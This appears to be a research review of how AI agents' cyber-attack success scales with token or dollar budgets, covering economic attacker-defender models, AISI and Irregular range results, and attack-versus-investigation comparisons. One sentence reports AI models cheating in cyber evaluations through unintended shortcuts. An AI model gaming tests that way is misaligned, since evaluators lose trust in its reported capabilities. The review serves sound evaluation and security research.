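At low effort, the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. As both sides increase their effort, the attacker finds more flaws, but the defender has already fixed a growing share of them. Equal increases in effort favor the attacker up to five units and the defender after that. The last column is a contour of the surface, and it bends sharply upward as the defender gets close to finding the last flaw.

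The turning point depends on what the attacker needs. If a single zero-day is enough to break in, the relevant measure is the attacker's chance of having at least one. Suppose each side finds one of the ten flaws per unit of effort. With one unit each, the attacker has a 90% chance of holding a zero-day. The chance is about 98% or higher from two to eight units each, returns to 90% at nine, and drops to zero at ten. By this measure, when both sides increase their effort equally, the defender gains almost nothing until it finds the last flaw.

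Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- full coverage of a weak point by the defender makes attacks there fail;
- with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every weak point;
- at some lower level of investment, the attacker can get well ahead at one point or more;
- the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and makes real progress if it succeeds at any of them.

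They compare defense to a wall along a border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is far more than twice as useful.

Missile defense probably fails the condition that the defender can cover everything. In the formula Garfinkel and Dafoe use, the defender divides its missiles evenly among the incoming ones, and each has a fixed chance of hitting its target. If that chance is 90%, ten missiles against ten let one through on average, and a hundred against a hundred let ten through. The number that get through keeps growing as both sides add missiles equally, unless the defender can deploy enough interceptors to cover everything, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt. They left phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages, to later work, but it may well behave the same way. If a filter stops 90% of messages, sending ten times as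 many means ten times as many get through, even if each is checked with the same care.

In this model, better AI tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort on both sides. They help attackers at first, then help defenders once defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that another effect may favor defenders from the beginning. Two sides using automated tools may find more of the same flaws than two sides relying on human experts, and an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that the defender has also found. In the extreme case, both sides use the same tool and it always finds flaws in the same order. A defender who puts in as much effort as the attacker then finds every flaw the attacker does, so there are no zero-days at any matched budget. A matched test that runs the same model on both sides could therefore make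 defense look stronger than it would be against an attacker with different tools.

### How far the argument reaches

This model is idealized and not based on data, though Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern held when they relaxed the model's assumptions one at a time. The most doubtful assumption is probably that no new flaws appear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) notes that new features, vendors' updates and new employees all create openings, and that even a security fix can introduce a flaw. Some attacks also need several flaws at once.

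Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, make the role of a fixed system precise. They study attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the argument covers any list of weaknesses. Suppose there are N of them, and in every round of testing each one that remains has at least a chance ε of being found. Suppose also that repairs work and later updates never undo them. The defender will then have fixed everything, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

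ln(N/δ) / ε rounds

If there are 1,000 weaknesses and each has a 1% chance of being found in a round, 991 rounds are enough to find them all with 95% certainty. Ten times as many weaknesses add only about 230 rounds, but weaknesses that are ten times harder to find require ten times as many rounds. The number of rounds needed for full coverage therefore depends mainly on the weaknesses that are hardest to find.

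If the list keeps growing, the guarantee becomes much weaker. Majumdar and Chavan show that each attack can still be blocked eventually while some other attack remains open at every moment, and an attacker needs only one open attack.

The zero-day model also counts a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* examined records of more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects from 2016 to 2024. Discoveries came in bursts, patches lagged because the capacity to make them was limited, and very long delays were common. A larger budget for finding flaws would do little to help a defender who is already behind on fixing them.

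The order can even be reversed. In Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, attacking AI has two effects: it makes attacks stronger, and it makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by learning to evade detection. The attacker's odds are

odds = q₀/(1 − q₀) × h(a) / (1 + δ(a) × d × s)

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, h(a) is the added strength of attacks, δ(a) is how effective each unit of defense remains, and *s* is a scaling factor. As an example, consider these invented values, which satisfy Bono's conditions: q₀ is 20%, *s* is 1, h(a) is √(1 + a) and δ(a) is 1/(1 + a/10). With 3 units on each side, the chance of a breach falls from 20% to 13%. With 99 units each, it is back to 20%, and with 9,999 it is 69%. It rises because the attacker's growing investment eventually offsets nearly all the extra defense, so δ(a) × d levels off near 10 while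 h(a) keeps rising.

Bono measures how intensively each side uses AI rather than how many dollars it spends, so the turning point doesn't translate into a budget. But his model and Garfinkel and Dafoe's are both reasonable, and they predict opposite changes along the diagonal, so we need measurements to choose between them.

Both models also cover only defenders that respond, and Murphy and Stone argue that many don't. They cite a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If attackers' budgets grow while a company's stays the same, the company moves straight down a column of the success surface, off the diagonal. In the invented surface above, when the attacker's budget rises from 1 unit to 100 and the defender's stays at 1, the attacker's chance of success rises from 9% to 91%.

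### What the target is worth

Whether an attacker would spend enough to reach a crossing depends on what it stands to gain. An attacker after money keeps spending only while each additional dollar has an expected return of at least a dollar. Murphy and Stone use this rule to explain why criminals leave so many poorly defended companies alone.

Go back to the first example, in which the attacker's chance of success is 0.30 + 0.20 × log₁₀(t) at *t* million tokens. Suppose a million tokens cost $125 and a successful attack is worth V dollars. The expected profit is

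V × (0.30 + 0.20 × log₁₀(t)) − 125t

At *t* million tokens, one more million raises the chance of success by about 0.087/t. That gain is worth its price until

t = 0.087 × V / 125

An attacker has a reason to reach the crossing, at 18 million tokens, only when the target is worth about $25,600 or more. For a $5,000 target, the attacker can justify using about 3.5 million tokens. Continuing to the crossing would cost about $1,800 more and add only about $700 in expected gains. For a $50,000 target, the attacker can justify about 35 million tokens, well past the crossing. If the defender gets the same number of tokens as the attacker, defense leads by 53% to 41% on the $5,000 target, and attack leads by 61% to 55% on the $50,000 target.

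This calculation assumes the attacker spends its whole budget even when it succeeds early. If the attacker instead stops spending once it breaks in, the limit for the $5,000 target rises to about 6.5 million tokens, and the limit for the $50,000 target rises beyond the 100 million tokens that the evaluator tested. The two targets are still on opposite sides of the crossing.

If tokens get cheaper, attackers can justify using proportionally more of them. At $25 per million, the $5,000 target justifies using about 17 million tokens, almost enough to reach the crossing. Besides paying for tokens, attackers need skilled people, who are scarce, and risk arrest, as Murphy and Stone point out. A government that wants military secrets may not weigh costs against profit.

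A better defense normally makes an attack less attractive, but a partial improvement can lead the attacker to make more attempts. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives an example in which a breach is worth $100,000 to the attacker and each attempt costs $10,000. If the attacker has to pay for all its attempts in advance and each has an independent 89% chance of success, it makes only one, because a second would add less than $10,000 in expected value. If the defender cuts the chance to 70%, a second attempt becomes worthwhile, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 91%. If the chance is below 10%, the attacker doesn't try at all. A defender that can afford only the cut to 70% may be no better off.

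A defender can also reduce the attacker's return by cutting intrusions short. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender chooses between finding flaws in advance and repairing damage faster, knowing that the attacker will adjust its effort in response. In their numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten break-ins without making them less likely. A success curve that counts only break-ins would not show that benefit.

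### One success against many attempts

If a successful attack is worth $100,000, a defense that stops 95% of attempts would deter an attacker who spends $10,000 per attempt, because each attempt would bring in only $5,000 on average. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $125, the average return is forty times the cost, and the attacker has a strong incentive to keep trying.

If the attempts are independent, the defense stops all twenty with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the attacker has a 64% chance of getting in for $2,500. To have a 95% chance of stopping all twenty, the defense would need a 99.7% chance of stopping each one. A test of one attack against one defense would still record a 95% success rate for the defender.

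This is the attacker's pass@20, and the multiplication is valid only if each attempt has the same 5% chance whatever happened before. Often it won't. These invented cases all start from a 5% chance on the first attempt:

| What happens over twenty attempts | Chance that the defense survives |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 5% chance | 36% |
| One system in twenty has a flaw the attacker always finds, and the rest have none it can find | 95% |
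| After each failure, there is a 20% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out | 79% |
| The attacker learns from each failure, and its chance rises by one percentage point | 4% |

Repeated runs of the same model may be close to the second case, because they tend to notice and miss the same things. The third case can't occur in a test that resets the target after every run, so such a test can overstate what repeated attempts would achieve against a defender who is watching. The fourth case can't occur in that test either if the agent starts each run with no memory of the last.

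Repeated attempts can make an attacker more likely to succeed even if the attempts aren't strictly independent. Majumdar and Chavan's calculation for defenders who search for flaws requires only a minimum chance of discovery in each round, regardless of earlier results, and the same reasoning applies to an attacker. If the attacker's chance of success on each attempt never falls below 5%, however often it has failed, the defense survives twenty attempts at most 36% of the time. An evaluator can look for such a minimum by attacking one defended system many times, without resetting it, and checking whether later attempts still succeed as often as early ones.

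## Experiments that vary the attacker's budget

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models on hacking tasks, have measured how an attacker's success grows with its budget. Nobody defends the targets in these tests, so the results all fall in the column of the success surface where the defender spends nothing.

### Narrow tasks at up to 50 million tokens

In a joint study in March 2026, AISI and Irregular each tested models released in November 2025 and earlier ones on a selection of their own private cyber tasks. AISI stopped each run at 50 million tokens, and Irregular at 1,000 turns, where a turn is one call to the model and the action that follows. Both used some form of context compaction.

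Until then, a bigger budget had rarely changed results much. Many models lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches. In the March tests, both older and newer models gained from larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and made good use of 10 to 50 times the tokens that evaluators usually allow.

In AISI's tests, models' success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the illustration of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator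 who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as ones the models couldn't solve.

AISI considers its samples large enough to show that budget matters but too small to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves and their plateaus could shift with more runs. It also can't say exactly how much of the gain comes from the model rather than the scaffold. Models with the same type of scaffold did differ in how well they used a large budget, which suggests that the model matters. The two organizations' curves agree in general shape, but they can't be compared more closely because 1,000 turns has no fixed equivalent in tokens. A turn late in a long conversation uses far more tokens than an early one.

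McFadyen and colleagues later reused AISI's data on ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, covering 71 CTF tasks with five runs per task. All ten models were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens, and AISI has since seen the latest models score even higher with budgets above 100 million.

McFadyen and colleagues also asked what makes a newer model's curve higher. They separated three quantities:

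- reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five runs, which rules out a single lucky success;
- reliability, the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach;
- efficiency, the number of output tokens that a solution takes.

On the CTF tasks, newer models improved in reach, reliability and efficiency, with the largest gains in reach and reliability on the harder tasks. The gain in efficiency also held among tasks that every model could solve. A newer attacker's curve therefore tends to start rising at a smaller budget and end higher. However, AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

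Some scores for the newest models are reported without a budget. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 226 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Irregular gives no token or turn limit for these runs, so readers can't place the two scores on a curve of success against budget. It reports that, at the same price per token, Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's. That fits the pattern of newer models needing fewer tokens, but it doesn't show how many of the 140 challenges Astra failed could be solved with a larger budget.

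### How the budget changes a time horizon

AISI often reports an attacker's skill as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes at a chosen success rate. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve drops to 80%. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

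A larger budget lengthens the horizon because the additional tasks it lets agents solve are mostly long ones. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for each of 78 CTF tasks and found that this minimum rose with task length. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week rise much faster than that and are best treated as loose approximations. The link between task length and tokens also helps explain why the average success rate rises so smoothly, because each increase in budget lets agents solve another group of slightly longer tasks.

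In July 2026 AISI calculated horizons at several token limits. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. The horizon for the most capable models of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. Under that power law, a budget twenty times as large should have extended the horizon at least twentyfold if tokens were the only obstacle. The actual increase was about sevenfold, so agents must also fail on longer tasks for other reasons.

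The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one. This is the expected result if newer models gain more from extra tokens, because a low cap then holds them back most.

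The 14-hour estimate is shaky. In May, the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI added longer tasks by July, the estimate extrapolates beyond the longest task. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already solved all six long tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved five of them every time under the cap, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. In May, AISI could not calculate a horizon without the cap. Its July method, a penalized logistic fit, can produce a finite estimate even then, but with so few failures on long tasks, the estimate depends partly on the penalty.

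### The cheapest budget per success

Giving an attacker more tokens raises both its success rate and its cost. Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. AISI and Irregular expected cost per success to fall and then rise as the token cap increases, and they found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

Suppose an attacker makes ten runs at a hard task and pays $1 per million tokens. Five runs succeed, after 8, 10, 12, 15 and 40 million tokens. The other five reach the cap without succeeding.

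| Cap, in millions of tokens | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $50 | No success |
| 8 | 1 | $80 | $80 |
| 10 | 2 | $98 | $49 |
| 15 | 4 | $135 | $34 |
| 20 | 4 | $165 | $41 |
| 40 | 5 | $285 | $57 |
| 100 | 5 | $585 | $117 |

With a very low token cap, the attacker pays for ten runs and abandons them all before they can succeed. Raising the cap to 15 million tokens lets four finish. Above that cap, most of the extra money goes to runs in which the model has made a fatal error, followed a dead end or met a problem it can't solve.

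AISI recommends looking for the lowest point of this curve, so that an evaluator doesn't overstate the cost of a success. But the lowest point can understate what the attacker is able to do. In this example it is at 15 million tokens, where the success rate is 40%. Allowing 40 million tokens would add one more successful run and raise the rate to 50%. An attacker who can start again at will should do so after 15 million tokens, as long as a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last one was. It makes sense to continue past that point if the attacker has only one chance at a valuable target.

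At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged under $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few hard tasks came close to $100. These are small sums for an attacker, but an evaluator has to run many tasks several times. At $10 a run, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

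Costs also vary widely between models at the same token cap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the estimated cost was $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At these prices, one Opus run costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. AISI calculated the open-weight estimates from the developers' advertised prices but ran the models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

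Whether those 71 runs are worth more depends on the task. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker would waste money by paying for Opus. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as the older Sonnet 4.5. Running it 71 times won't help if it stalls at the same step every time.

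### Progress through a simulated network

In "The Last Ones", the agent starts inside a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which involve exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used, usually up to 100 million per run.

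Curves from the range show that a small budget can mislead evaluators even when they compare two attackers. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model AISI tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 continued to about step 16. An evaluator with a small budget would have rated GLM-5.2 at least equal to Opus 4.6. AISI can't tell from the curves whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

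A larger budget doesn't always change the ranking. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and it still matched Opus 4.6 when AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues examined the range curves of five models and found that GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had leveled off, probably for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 appears to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps, and a run can't improve once it has finished all 32.

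The finding that performance levels off is fragile because it rests on five runs per model. If every step counts equally, one extra step in one of the five runs raises the average by 0.6 percentage points. If that step comes between 50 million and 100 million tokens, it alone produces a slope of about two points per tenfold increase in tokens, twice the threshold that McFadyen and colleagues use for a plateau. AISI wrote in May that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

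The number of runs also changes along some of the curves. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the curves for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex average 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but five from there to 100 million. If those five happened to be better or worse than the rest, the curve would shift at 10 million tokens for a reason unrelated to the budget.

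### Who has finished the range

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. A month later AISI tested a later saved version of the same model, which finished in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished three times.

In July, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished the range once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. By then, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished the range, and the best two had done so in six and seven out of ten attempts.

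The last column of the table below gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's true completion rate, calculated from the number of attempts. The zeros are inferred from the fact that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish.

| Model | Month of report (2026) | Token cap | Completed | True rate could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7, each | April | 10M | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
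| Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex, each | April | 100M | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each | April | 100M | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April | 100M | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 100M | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 100M | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 100M | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Best released closed-weight model (unnamed) | July | 100M | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

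The intervals are so wide that most neighboring rows could be in the wrong order. The zeros at 10 million tokens are almost uninformative, because no model has finished the range with fewer than 30 million. If both Mythos checkpoints had the same true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three successes would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Better evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger comes from "Cooling Tower", a second range built around industrial control equipment. The newer checkpoint finished it in three of ten attempts, but the earlier one got stuck in the ordinary office systems and could not finish.

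Judging by their titles, none of the posts AISI published between the Kimi K3 assessment and late October 2026 reports a newer result on its ranges. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets a flag through a shortcut the evaluators didn't intend, the attempt still counts as a success on the curve unless someone catches the shortcut.

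### An attacker that nobody is watching

AISI's ranges have no active defender and lack much of the security software that companies use, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI note that "The Last Ones" was also deliberately built with an attack path, so a route to the goal always exists. AISI therefore limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks that the attacker has already entered.

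Alarms would probably matter most at the largest budgets, because an agent that works for longer does more that a defender could notice. Suppose that for every million tokens the agent uses, there is a 2% chance that a defender notices it and shuts it out. A run that needs 30 million tokens would then finish undetected 55% of the time, and one that needs 90 million only 16% of the time. Alarms would therefore most reduce the successes that require large budgets, and the curve would flatten much earlier than AISI's curves do. How much earlier depends on the defender's own budget and skill, which none of these tests varied.

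Irregular's results give some reason to think that evasion is a separate skill. Average success on its multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra, but success on its evasion tasks only rose from 51% to 52%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Starting each test run from the beginning could make a real attack look harder than it is, because a real attacker may find a system that someone else has already broken into. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made. If a defender cleans up only part of an intrusion, the next attacker may need a much smaller budget.

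The sweeps also don't measure how a defender's performance changes with budget. An attacker that gains five points each time its token budget doubles may be pulling ahead of defenders or falling behind them, depending on how much the same tokens would improve a defender's patching or monitoring. Some of the attacker's gain may be available to defenders too. AISI's narrow tasks require the agent to find weaknesses as well as exploit them, and defenders have told AISI that recent models are significantly better at finding flaws. A model that finds more flaws with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million could find them for the software's owner.

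RAND argues that tests of AI attackers should include active defenders, and AISI has said it will add ranges with live monitoring and incident response. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) already sets an attacking agent against a defending one.

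## Attack and incident investigation tested at the same cost caps

Kassianik and colleagues tested the same models on attack and defense over a range of budgets, using dollars per task for both. In their July 2026 results, agents attacked Cybench's 39 challenges and answered Splunk's 31 investigation questions. The agents had the same basic design for both jobs and usually the same $2.10 cap. Each model attempted every task three times, for 117 attack runs and 93 investigation runs.

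The 31 questions concern two incidents, a defaced website and a Cerber ransomware infection. Each question has its own run and its own cap. For 23 of them, the prompt includes the answers to earlier questions, so the agent usually continues an investigation rather than starting one. The cap counts only model costs for attackers, but for investigators it also counts the cost of web searches and domain lookups.

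### From $0.80 to the full budget

Kassianik and colleagues compared their replayed scores at $0.80 with those of the full runs to see what the extra money achieved. Attack scores are shares of runs, and investigation scores are shares of points. The 95% intervals in brackets come from repeatedly redrawing the set of tasks at random.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 → full | Gain in points | Investigation, $0.80 → full | Gain in points |
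|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% → 93.9% | 2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 74.1% → 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | Not tested | 73.8% → 77.8% | 4.0 (0.0 to 9.6) |

Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash gained much more on attack than on investigation. GPT-5.5 gained more on investigation, but the 4.3-point difference between its two gains is small enough to be chance. DeepSeek v4 Pro isn't evidence either way, because its attack cap was only $0.75.

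The interval of exactly zero for DeepSeek v4 Flash overstates the certainty of the result. The model earned no points from runs that cost more than $0.80, so every resampled set of questions also shows no gain.

Kassianik and colleagues also ran this model again with a cap of $4.20. Its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, with an interval for the difference from −4.9 to +6.9 points. But the agent didn't use the larger allowance. The 93 runs cost $43.50 in total under the lower cap and $39.29 under the higher one, or less than $0.50 per run in both cases. The cap therefore seldom stopped the agent, and the test doesn't measure what the agent would have achieved if it had actually spent another two dollars on each question.

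Some investigation runs stopped at the 250-message limit rather than the cost cap, so a higher dollar cap couldn't have helped them. DeepSeek v4 Flash hit the message limit in 8 of 93 runs under the $2.10 cap and in 14 of 93 under the $4.20 cap.

### Whether the lead changes hands

If a larger budget could reverse the lead, the higher score should switch from one job to the other somewhere between $0.80 and the full cap. It doesn't for any of the four models:

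| Model | Leader at $0.80 | Leader at full cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Investigation, by 35.7 points | Investigation, by 19.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | Attack, by 3.1 | Attack, by 13.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Attack, by 17.4 | Attack, by 13.0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Investigation, by 29.9 | Investigation, by 33.9 |

The size of the lead changes by 16 points for Opus 4.8 and 10 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. With so few tasks, the difference between a model's two scores at the full cap has a margin of error of roughly 15 to 21 points. Investigation therefore has a clear lead with Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, but the leads for attack with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash could be due to chance.

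For some models, the attack and investigation scores may cross just outside the tested range of cost caps. Kassianik and colleagues tabulate both scores only at $0.80 and the full cap, so any other crossing can only be estimated. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained about 7.4 points on attack per doubling of the cap. If its attack score falls at that rate below $0.80 and its investigation score stays at 73%, the two meet at about $0.60. If both of Opus 4.8's trends continue at higher caps, its scores meet at about $6.70, where both would be 97%. The Opus estimate is optimistic for the attacker, since progress normally slows when only the hardest challenges remain.

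Even a measured crossing between such different tasks would not settle which side is ahead. The ranking can change while the budget stays fixed, depending on how the evaluator scores the investigation. Besides the share of points, Kassianik and colleagues report the plain share of questions answered correctly. For five of the models they ran in July, attack leads by the first measure and investigation by the second:

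| Model | Attack | Investigation, share of points | Investigation, share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 78.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 77.9% | 88.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 76.5% | 67.2% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 73.5% | 68.2% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.6% | 71.2% | 86.0% |

Refusals affect the scores even more. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol in this table come from runs after OpenAI verified the researchers' account. In an earlier set of runs, before verification, Sol refused 106 of the 117 attack runs and scored 9.4%, so it found the flag in all 11 runs it didn't refuse. Terra refused 39 and succeeded in 77 of the other 78. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored zero on attack because content filters stopped every run, but it earned 88.4% of the investigation points. Refusals on the investigation questions were rare.

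Sol scored 82 points higher on investigation than on attack before verification, and 8 points higher on attack afterwards, with the same $2.10 cap on attack both times. Before verification, its attack score would have stayed near 9% at almost any budget, and a reader who didn't know about the refusals might have mistaken that for a limit of skill. The low score is useful to a company that relies on the public version of a model, because the company will face those refusals. It gives little information about an attacker who has a verified account or an open-weight model.

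All three GPT-5.6 models scored 12 to 14 points lower on investigation in the later set of runs, and verification can't explain everything that changed between the two sets. Kassianik and colleagues point out that the date and the provider's systems may have differed as well as the account's status. The unexplained drops are about twice as large as the biggest investigation gain in the replay. Separate runs at different budgets would have the same problem, which the replay avoids.

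### How differently investigation scales

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that investigation doesn't scale with budget the way attack does. They argue that an attacker uses extra money to explore for longer, run more commands and recover from false starts, while an investigator often spends it on more searches after missing the crucial field in the logs. They offer this as a lesson for designing evaluations rather than a final claim about real security teams.

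Some of the difference comes from where the scores start. Opus 4.8 had already earned 91.3% of the investigation points at $0.80, so it could gain at most 8.7 more, compared with 44.4 on attack. With the extra money, it gained 18.8 points on attack and 2.6 on investigation. Those gains are 42% and 30% of the points it had left, a much smaller difference. GPT-5.5 started near the top on attack instead, which seems to explain why it looked like an exception to the pattern. It gained 31% of its remaining points on attack and 27% on investigation. Starting scores don't explain DeepSeek v4 Flash's results as easily. It gained 43% of its remaining points on attack but none of the 27 it had left on investigation.

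Splunk's exercise is also old and public, and some models know the answers. Kassianik and colleagues asked six models the questions without logs or tools. Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. When the prompt also included the answers to earlier questions, as it does in the full test, they reached 74.8% and 62.1%. Access to the evidence therefore added only about 19 percentage points to each model's final score.

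Remembered answers cost almost nothing, so they raise investigation scores at the lowest cost caps and leave less room for improvement at higher ones. They could also make the attack and investigation curves cross. With a cap of a few cents, an agent can still recall an answer, but finding a flag usually takes a series of commands. GPT-5.5 may well score higher on investigation than on attack at that cap, then higher on attack as the cap rises. Such a crossing would be due more to the exercise's age than to the economics of defense.

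Other models seem to have done far more real investigating. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18.9% without tools, even with the earlier answers, and 83.7% with tools. Fable 5 rose from 19.9% to 88.4%. Their curves would be a better test of whether spending more helps an investigator, but the replay doesn't include them.

Kassianik and colleagues also point out that the models that cost the most to run weren't the best investigators. Opus 4.8 earned the highest score with 603 tool calls over its 93 runs. GPT-5.5 made 1,481 calls, cost almost twice as much and scored 12.8 points lower. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort increased its total cost from $56.42 to $64.57 and its score by only 0.4 points. Because this last comparison keeps the model fixed, it gives some evidence about the effect of spending, though the increase in spending was small.

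The comparison between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shows that one model is better at incident investigation. The same is largely true of attack, where GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the four replayed models and found most of its flags at low cost, with far fewer tool calls than DeepSeek v4 Flash. In either job, a weaker model can need more calls and still score lower. Whether it would do better with a larger budget is a separate question.

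Attack performance does not always improve with budget, even on Cybench. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated a range of token limits for two unnamed models and found that their Cybench success rates were very low and almost flat across the initial budget. Success rates can stay flat because a model lacks the skill to use more tokens, whether it is attacking or defending.

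The evidence for a general difference between attack and investigation is weak because it comes mainly from DeepSeek v4 Flash, one incident exercise and a fairly narrow range of caps. Still, the results give a company that uses these agents on similar questions good reason to expect little benefit from raising a $2.10 cap.

### Investigation with more turns and more tries

Few studies appear to vary a defender's budget. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) does, and its results contradict the idea that defensive performance stays flat as the budget grows. Its agents investigated eight simulated attacks on a fictional company by querying 57 tables of logs from the company's Microsoft cloud account. A correct answer to one of the 589 test questions earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains an earlier step of the solution, with 0.4 for the step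 just before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on.

Wu and colleagues varied the number of turns, where each turn is one database query or a final answer. Rewards rose steeply between 5 and 15 turns, then leveled off between 15 and 25. OpenAI's o4-mini went from about 0.07 to 0.37 over the whole range, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash started at about the same level and reached only 0.3. Smaller models gained less. Even the best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, so the plateau was not caused by models reaching the maximum reward.

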